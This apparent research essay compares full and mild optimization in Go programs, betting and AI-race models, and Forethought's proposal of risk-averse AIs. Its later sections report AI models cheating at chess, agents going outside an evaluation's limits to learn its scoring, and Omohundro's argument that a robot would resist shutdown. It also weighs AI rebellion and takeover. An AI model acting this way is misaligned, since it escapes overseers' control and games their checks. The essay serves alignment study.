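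Others replied that losing the game ends whatever else the weaker player wanted to do in it. They also argued that energy differs from pawns, since any energy one side uses is unavailable to the other. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the same discussion under another title, accepted that AIs with no concern for people would not leave them the sunlight, but cited an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that an AI might care about people a little. A sceptic answered that even an AI with some charity would have countless possible uses for it, and asked why it should choose humans.

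The two sides were partly discussing different kinds of surplus. In a settled Go game, an extra point is worth nothing to a program that counts only wins. Sunlight would nearly always be worth something to an AI that could use the energy for more checks, better defences or more computing power, as Bostrom's paperclip agent would. The points AlphaGo gave up are therefore weak evidence that such an AI would leave any sunlight over. They better support Christiano's argument, because they show how little concern an AI would need to leave a surplus that was almost worthless to it.

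### Behaviour that tells the two apart

A half-point win is consistent with full optimization, mild optimization, or luck. An observer can learn more from how a program behaves in four situations.

| Situation | Full optimizer of win probability | Mild optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortably ahead, with effort to spare | Uses it if it helps at all | Stops when the position is good enough |
| A small threat to a safe lead | Removes it, whatever the cost in points | May leave it alone |
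| Losing | Tries anything that raises its chances | Keeps to ordinary moves |
| New actions become available | Uses any that help it win | Avoids unusual or extreme ones |

Many programs search for less time when they are ahead for reasons unrelated to mildness, so it is hard to judge mildness by effort. Baier and Winands (2015), in *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested rules for dividing a fixed amount of thinking time among the moves of a game. One rule, which other programmers had introduced earlier, makes a program think longer when its estimated chance of winning is low, and therefore less when it leads. The reason for the rule is that a losing program may have no better use for its time later, while a leading program can save time for a position where extra thought matters more.

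Another of their rules stops a search once more searching cannot change the move. Suppose a program is set to search for 10 seconds at 1,000 simulations a second. After 6 seconds, the most-visited move has 5,000 visits and the runner-up has 700. Even if all 4,000 remaining simulations went to the runner-up, it would reach only 4,700, so the program can stop 4 seconds early and still play the same move.

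Baier and Winands also tried a riskier version that stops searching when the runner-up is merely unlikely to catch up. This saves time for later moves at a small risk of playing a worse move now. Rules of this kind clearly improved play in Go and were the most effective approach in all five games they tested. Because they help a program win more often with limited time, a full optimizer should use them too.

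A better test would give the program time that it cannot save for later and check whether it uses that time. AlphaGo's steady pace of about a minute a move against Lee gives little sign that it reduced its effort when it was ahead. KataGo's sample settings do add an element of mild optimization by shortening its search in won positions, but they don't change what the program tries to maximize.

Threats of the right size are a clearer test. Suppose a program has a 99.2 percent chance of winning, and a defensive move would raise this to 99.7 percent but lose 3 points. A full optimizer would defend, while a satisficer with a level of 95 percent would have no reason to, since it is already well above that level, although its rule also permits the defence. The threat should not be much smaller than this, because near 100 percent even a full optimizer may fail to tell the moves apart. Elf may have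 made this kind of error in the position Spight described, where it did not play the move that would have settled the game.

Programs that count only wins look least mild when they are losing. Crazy Stone, and AlphaGo in game 4, made desperate moves that were often bad even as gambles, but such moves are consistent with ignoring the size of a loss. A quantilizer based on human play would rarely have chosen them, because good players hardly ever make them. AlphaGo's eventual resignation does not count as restraint, since DeepMind had set the threshold for resigning.

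The most important difference would appear if a program could do more than play legal moves. AlphaGo had no way to distract Lee, tamper with the clock or obtain more computers, so we can't infer from its good conduct whether it would have done these things if they had helped it win. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this point in a 2008 talk, arguing that even a chess-playing robot would resist attempts to turn it off unless its designers were very careful (*AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives*, Self-Aware Systems, 2009).

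A later version of his argument, in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the robot the goal of winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot cannot win any more games once it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

Unlike that robot, whose goal is unlimited, AlphaGo has a goal that covers a single game. An AI with such a goal would have the same reason to stay switched on until the game ended, but none afterwards. To act on that reason, it would also need to know that it could be unplugged and have some way to prevent it. AlphaGo's model of the world contains only a board, stones and legal moves. It is harmless because of the limits on what it can do, not because it pursues its goal mildly.

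Newer systems have had more actions available to them. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some language models told to win at chess tried to cheat when they faced a much stronger opponent. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that many OpenAI agents had gone far outside the limits of a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently in large part to learn how it was scored. These systems learned in a very different way from AlphaGo, so their behaviour does not predict what a Go program would do. But they show that giving an AI a narrow task does not ensure that it will use narrow methods when other actions are available.

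### Programs that aim for less than the most

Some programs aim for a narrow win. KaTrain, a free program for studying Go with the help of KataGo, includes an opponent called KataJigo (*jigo* is Japanese for a tied game) that tries to win by half a point. From the moves KataGo suggests, it picks the one with an expected lead closest to half a point. When its human opponent makes a mistake, KataJigo typically answers with a mistake of about the same size, which keeps the game close.

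The normal model shows how far this is from AlphaGo's way of playing. Suppose a program can choose among three moves.

| Move | Expected lead | Spread | Chance of winning | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the most points | 10 | 10 | 84.1% | A program that maximizes margin |
| Slack but safe | 6 | 5 | 88.5% | AlphaGo |
| Gives back nearly all the lead | 0.5 | 10 | 52.0% | KataJigo |

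AlphaGo would never choose a 52 percent chance of winning over an 88.5 percent chance. KataJigo makes that choice because it aims for a close score, even while the result is still very uncertain. It can often still win because KataGo is much stronger than the people who use KaTrain and can win back points later.

KataJigo is not a mild optimizer either, even though it was made to be a gentle opponent. It looks for the move that brings the lead as close as possible to half a point, so it ranks a move that brings the lead to 0.6 above one that brings it to 0.7. Like the broom in Soares's example, it has a moderate target but does not pursue it moderately.

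Work on aspiration-based agents tries to change both a program's target and how it chooses actions. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician in Germany, and several colleagues developed the approach in a series of posts from 2023 and 2024, which appear on LessWrong's topic page *Mild optimization*. The user gives the agent an aspiration, meaning an expected result to achieve. The agent chooses actions that, on average, neither exceed the aspiration nor fall short of it.

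Suppose a Go program should win 80 percent of its games, and it has one move with a 95 percent chance of winning and another with a 50 percent chance. It can play the stronger move with probability p and the weaker one otherwise, where

0.95p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.80,

which gives p = 2/3. After the opponent replies, the program sets a new aspiration for the new position and chooses again, so that the average over all the ways the game might go stays at 80 percent.

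An agent can usually reach an aspiration in many ways, just as a Go program that is indifferent among winning moves can choose any of them. In a 2024 paper, Simon Dima, Simon Fischer, Heitzig and Joss Oliver proposed using this freedom for safety, for example by preferring actions that lead to more conservative behaviour. Their method can handle several goals at once and guarantees that the agent meets all of its aspirations on average, if this is possible and the agent's model is correct. An agent with a faulty model could still miss its aspiration badly, just as AlphaGo misjudged game 4.

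Forethought has discussed a different approach, in which AIs are averse to risk because they value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI might prefer a safe, modest reward to a gamble on seizing power. It would still maximize expected value, so its caution would come from what it maximizes, as AlphaGo's does when it leads. An aspiration-based Go program would be easy to tell apart from both, because it would deliberately lose about one game in five against an opponent it could beat every time.

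## Does caution cost anything against an opponent that shows none?

AlphaGo protects a lead only to raise its chance of winning, so if its estimates are right, this caution doesn't reduce that chance, however reckless the opponent is. Caution can also come from a fixed rule, such as always choosing the move with the least uncertain result. A player who follows such a rule stays cautious even when caution makes a loss more likely.

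In the SAI tests, a network that played only to win did better against a fully greedy copy of itself, which played for as many points as possible, than against a copy that also played only to win. This was true with either colour, so ignoring the margin did not hurt the network against the greedy copy.

### Fixed caution from behind

In the normal model, the effect of a narrow spread depends on who is ahead.

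| Expected lead | Chance of winning with a spread of 5 | Chance of winning with a spread of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points ahead | 88.5% | 72.6% |
| Level | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 6 points behind | 11.5% | 27.4% |

A player who always picks the narrow spread does well when ahead, but when the player is 6 points behind, the same habit cuts the chance of winning from 27.4 to 11.5 percent.

Suppose a reckless opponent stakes 6 points on a coin flip in a level game, and the player alone then chooses a narrow or wide spread. A player who picks the narrow spread after winning the flip and the wide one after losing it wins 58.0 percent of games, while one who always picks the narrow spread wins 50 percent. If the opponent wins the flip 60 percent of the time, these figures fall to 51.9 and 42.3 percent. Always picking the narrow spread does the most harm when the opponent has won the flip.

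Imposed caution can also do little harm. Watson's betting limits, for example, lowered its chance of winning by about 0.3 percentage points per game. The harm depends on how often the rule overrides a better choice and how much better that choice is.

The dice game Pig gives exact figures for a different fixed rule. Two players race to 100 points. On each turn, a player rolls a die repeatedly and adds up the results, until they either hold to bank the total or roll a 1, which ends the turn and wipes out its points. The other five numbers average 4, so with k unbanked points, another roll gains 5/6 × 4 points on average and loses k/6. The two are equal when k is 20, which gives the common rule "hold at 20".

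In the dice game Pig, a player who follows the "hold at 20" rule ends a turn once it has earned at least 20 points. This maximizes the expected points per turn but takes no account of the score. *Playing Pig Optimally* (2020) describes how the computer scientist Todd Neller calculated the strategy that maximizes the chance of winning, which is generally bolder when behind and more conservative when ahead. When both players use that strategy, the one who starts wins 53 percent of games. A starting player who instead holds at 20 against an optimal opponent wins only 47.8 percent.

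The rule fails badly near the end of a game. If the opponent has 99 points and the player has 78 banked and 20 unbanked, holding leaves the opponent a 5/6 chance of winning on the next roll. Rolling again gives the player a 5/6 chance of winning immediately.

People seem to lean towards caution in such games. *Hold or roll* (2014) reports three experiments on similar races, in which players held more often than they should have. The bias was much smaller when they had to commit to their choices in advance.

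Sports coaches make a related mistake, according to research co-authored by the psychologist Tom Gilovich (Medical Xpress, 2018). They often avoid a play that could win or lose the game immediately and choose one that could lead to overtime, even when the first play gives a better chance of winning. Suppose a basketball team is two points behind with one shot left. A three-point shot with a 33 percent chance of success is better than a two-point shot with a 50 percent chance, because the two-point shot only ties the game and, if each team is equally likely to win in overtime, leads to a win just 25 percent of the time.

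### When a lead carries over

A small lead is enough in Go because the game has a fixed end, the result depends only on who finishes ahead, and extra points have no value afterwards. Safe play can be a poor choice when extra points are still useful after the game.

Suppose a match has two rounds. In round 1, safe play gives a lead of 1 point for certain. Greedy play gives a lead of 10 points with 90 percent probability and a deficit of 1 point otherwise. If round 1 decides the match, safe play wins every time and greedy play wins 90 percent of the time.

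Now suppose the lead carries over into a second round between equal players, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The chances of winning the match are:

- Safe play: Φ(1/10) = 54.0 percent.
- Greedy play: 0.9 × Φ(10/10) + 0.1 × Φ(−1/10) = 0.757 + 0.046 = 80.3 percent.

A 1-point lead adds little to the chance of winning when so much is still undecided. Safe play would be better only if the second round had a spread of less than about 0.75 points.

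A program that maximized its chance of winning the whole match would therefore play greedily in round 1. It would go wrong only if its designers had made winning round 1 its sole goal.

A single Go game and a one-match football final resemble the first case. A two-match football tie resembles the second, because goals from both matches count towards the total. So does a cycling stage race, in which riders carry time gaps from one day to the next. A company can invest this year's profit in next year's products, so a larger lead rarely stops being useful.

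The prizes can also determine which case applies. *A Resource Allocation Tournament* (2026) compares players who earn a prize for each match they win with players who earn one only for winning the whole tournament. The first group should care about every match, while the second may have to give up expected points to improve their chance of finishing first.

*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) adds that early wins can discourage a rival. In contests where only the number of past wins matters, an early result affects all later play, and a frontrunner can keep building its advantage. A large early lead is then worth more than its points, because the rival puts in less effort.

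Even so, leaders can have good reason to be cautious when leads persist. Cabral and Anderson's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* models players whose earnings at each moment rise with their lead, up to a limit, and who can change the variance of their progress but not its average. Patient players choose safety when they are far enough ahead and risk when they are far enough behind.

In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu (2023) lets the risky choice change average progress as well as its uncertainty. Two players pay a running cost to stay in a race and can drop out at any time. They can choose safe effort, which makes steady progress, or a risky move, which makes uncertain progress. A breakthrough can end the race at any moment, and whoever is ahead then takes the whole prize.

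| Average progress from the risky move | Follower, until dropping out | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| No better than safe effort | Gambles | Plays safe |
| Somewhat better | Gambles | Plays safe with a small lead, gambles when the follower is close to dropping out |
| Much better | Gambles | Gambles |

A leader who always plays safe makes no mistake in the first row, even though the follower gambles constantly. In the middle row, this leader misses a chance to drive the follower out, and in the last row it gives up faster progress throughout. In these results, caution hurts a leader only when the risky move is more productive on average.

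### Stakes that compound

When players can bet their winnings again, they can be too cautious or too bold. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets a fixed share of their money on a coin flip that they win 60 percent of the time. Each win pays the amount bet.

| Share bet each time | Average wealth after 100 bets | Median wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.70 | $2.40 |
| 20% | $50.50 | $7.49 |
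| 50% | $13,781 | $0.03 |
| 100% | $82.8 million | $0 |

A gambler who maximizes average wealth bets everything each time and is almost certain to lose it all, because the huge average comes from the tiny chance of winning every bet. *Diversification and limited information in the Kelly game* (2008) explains that John Kelly proposed maximizing the long-run growth rate instead, which for this coin means betting 20 percent of current wealth each time. According to *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios in Continuous Time* (2019), Leo Breiman proved in 1961 that a Kelly bettor will almost surely end up ahead of anyone using an essentially different strategy.

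After one flip, someone who bets everything on every flip is ahead of the Kelly bettor 60 percent of the time, but after ten flips, only 0.6 percent of the time. A longer contest therefore favors the moderate player, the reverse of the two-round example. The results differ because a failed gamble here loses the reckless player everything, while in the two-round match it left the player only 1 point behind.

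Even a short contest can favour the Kelly bet under slightly different rules. *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (Bell and Cover 2011, first published in 1980) analyses two investors who each want to finish with more money than the other. They may randomize how much they invest, as long as the average stays the same. If the Kelly bettor first swaps each dollar for a random amount between $0 and $2, the player who bets everything wins a single round only half the time.

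Economic growth could reward early leads much more strongly than a betting game does. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what might happen if AI could do all human work, so that a larger economy could produce more AI workers and grow faster. In its simplest model, an economy that starts with output Y₀ reaches

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

at time t, where k sets the speed of growth. Suppose one country starts 10 percent larger than another. By the time the smaller country has doubled its output, the gap is 22 percent. Once the smaller country has grown tenfold, the larger one is 11 times its size. With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the gap would stay at 10 percent.

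This is the main reason to doubt that Go is a good guide to such rivalries. A country that settled for a narrow lead, or let a bolder rival move slightly ahead, might never recover. But the model leaves out trade and copying. Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Followers can also copy technology that the leader had to invent.

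Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to prevent copying. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replied that ideas leak at an ordinary human pace, too slowly for others to keep up with a country progressing 100 times faster than normal. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

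### Safe and unsafe players in a race

Few experiments have tested cautious AI designs directly against maximizers, and none published appears to have matched a quantilizer against a full maximizer in a competitive game. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) compares a quantilizing agent with an ordinary learning agent on a small grid where some squares report false rewards. Over 100 runs of a million steps, the quantilizer collected similar reported rewards and much higher true rewards. But each agent was alone on the grid, so no rival could exploit the quantilizer's restraint.

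Satisficers have at least a mathematical guarantee. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021) examines whether a player has a strategy that keeps its total cost below a set level whatever the opponent does. If one exists, even a maximizing opponent cannot defeat it. The paper's method for finding such a strategy was also faster and more reliable than computing the best possible result. A winning strategy in Go gives the same kind of guarantee, since it ensures a margin above zero against any reply. The guarantee is useful only if meeting the level is enough, and it may not be when one game leads into another.

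Models of technology races pit cautious players against reckless ones. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modeled developers who must complete W steps to win a prize B. Safe developers move at speed 1, while unsafe ones move at a faster speed s but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains.

If the prize matters far more than income along the way, the average payoffs per round, in units of B/W, are roughly as follows.

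| Player | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

In this model, developers tend to copy whichever behaviour does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Safe behaviour wins that comparison when 1/2 is greater than 3s(1 − p)/2, or

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

At a speed of 1.5, safe developers prevail only if the risk of a setback exceeds 78 percent. But two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 33 percent. Between those levels, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off if all were safe. In very long races, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, safe developers can prevail at lower risks.

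Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar race with 338 people in pairs. A safe choice moved a player 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Players who won or tied risked a setback if they had made unsafe choices. The chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who had always chosen the unsafe option, and proportionally smaller for those who had chosen it less often.

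The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They were also more likely to choose it when behind and less likely when ahead, as the normal model would suggest. The researchers had not planned the analyses that produced these last results, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of their two main versions.

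They then modelled how four strategies would spread in a population. With strong selection for higher payoffs, the most successful strategy depended on the maximum risk:

- At 10 percent, it was to play unsafely every time.
- At 60 percent, it was to start unsafely and then respond to the opponent's last move.
- At 90 percent, it was to start safely and then respond to the opponent's last move.

Always playing safely was not the best strategy at any of these levels. Cautious players did best when they could adapt to a reckless opponent.

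### Proposals for risk-averse AI

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue for making AI systems cautious even if this makes them worse at acquiring resources. They worry that an AI with harmful goals might rebel because it has little to lose, and suggest paying AIs to cooperate. An AI that values each extra dollar much less than the last would accept a small payment, while one that cares only about how many resources it gets on average would demand an enormous one.

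Their example is an AI that values wealth of w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This value can never exceed 1. If a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of capturing the resources of the whole universe, it is worth at most 0.5 to the AI. A 51 percent chance of receiving $394 is worth slightly more:

0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) = 0.5001.

The AI would therefore take the payment. Its willingness to accept a given gamble doesn't depend on its wealth, whereas a Go program takes more risks when it falls behind.

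Such an AI would do badly in the earlier betting game. It would bet about $20 each time, whatever its wealth, by the formula above. Starting with $1,000, it would typically have about $1,400 after 100 bets. A Kelly bettor starting with the same amount would typically have about $7,500, and would be ahead of the cautious AI about 82 percent of the time. Forethought counts this reluctance to invest as an advantage, because a misaligned AI could not easily build up enough wealth to take control.

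Developers would still want their AIs to take sensible risks with other people's money. Thornley and MacAskill propose designing the AIs' payments to encourage this, as hedge funds do for traders who dislike risking their own wealth. For example, a fund could pay the AI $60 for a profit of $500 and $230 for a profit of $1,000. The AI values $230 about twice as much as $60, so it would consider a sure profit of $500 about as good as an even chance of $1,000. It could then compete boldly for the fund. This works only where the fund can measure the results, and many important tasks, including AI safety research, are hard to evaluate.

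Rivals might also try to hire the AI. If it sees a 51 percent chance that its developer will pay $394 and a 50 percent chance that an outsider will pay any sum, however large, it stays with the developer. But it would choose an outsider that it trusted slightly more than the developer to pay. The payments also wouldn't restrain an AI that was almost certain a rebellion would succeed.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train four language models to show this kind of caution. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, trained the models to behave as if they had been given such a description, and tested them on decisions in unfamiliar forms, such as choices buried in a longer task. The best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained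 directly on the original type of question. With the two Gemma models, direct training worked at least as well.

The training also made the larger Gemma model too cautious, and it turned down favourable gambles throughout a test of whether it had learned the right degree of caution. Another side effect was that all four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, which could be a handicap wherever early investments bring later gains.

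One of the test questions shows how much this caution can cost. An AI with $70,000 must choose between two gambles.

| Choice | Chance of a gain | Chance of losing all $70,000 | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended answer | 86% chance of $28,000 | 14% | +$14,280 |
| Risk-neutral answer | 78% chance of $890,000 | 22% | +$678,800 |

If two AIs made these choices independently, the risk-neutral one would finish richer 78 percent of the time and the cautious one about 19 percent. Dhoot and colleagues tested their models without a competitor, so nobody has measured how the models would fare against one. For Thornley and MacAskill's purpose, the cautious AI only needs to prefer a reliable payment to a rebellion that might fail, even if it finishes poorer than its competitor.
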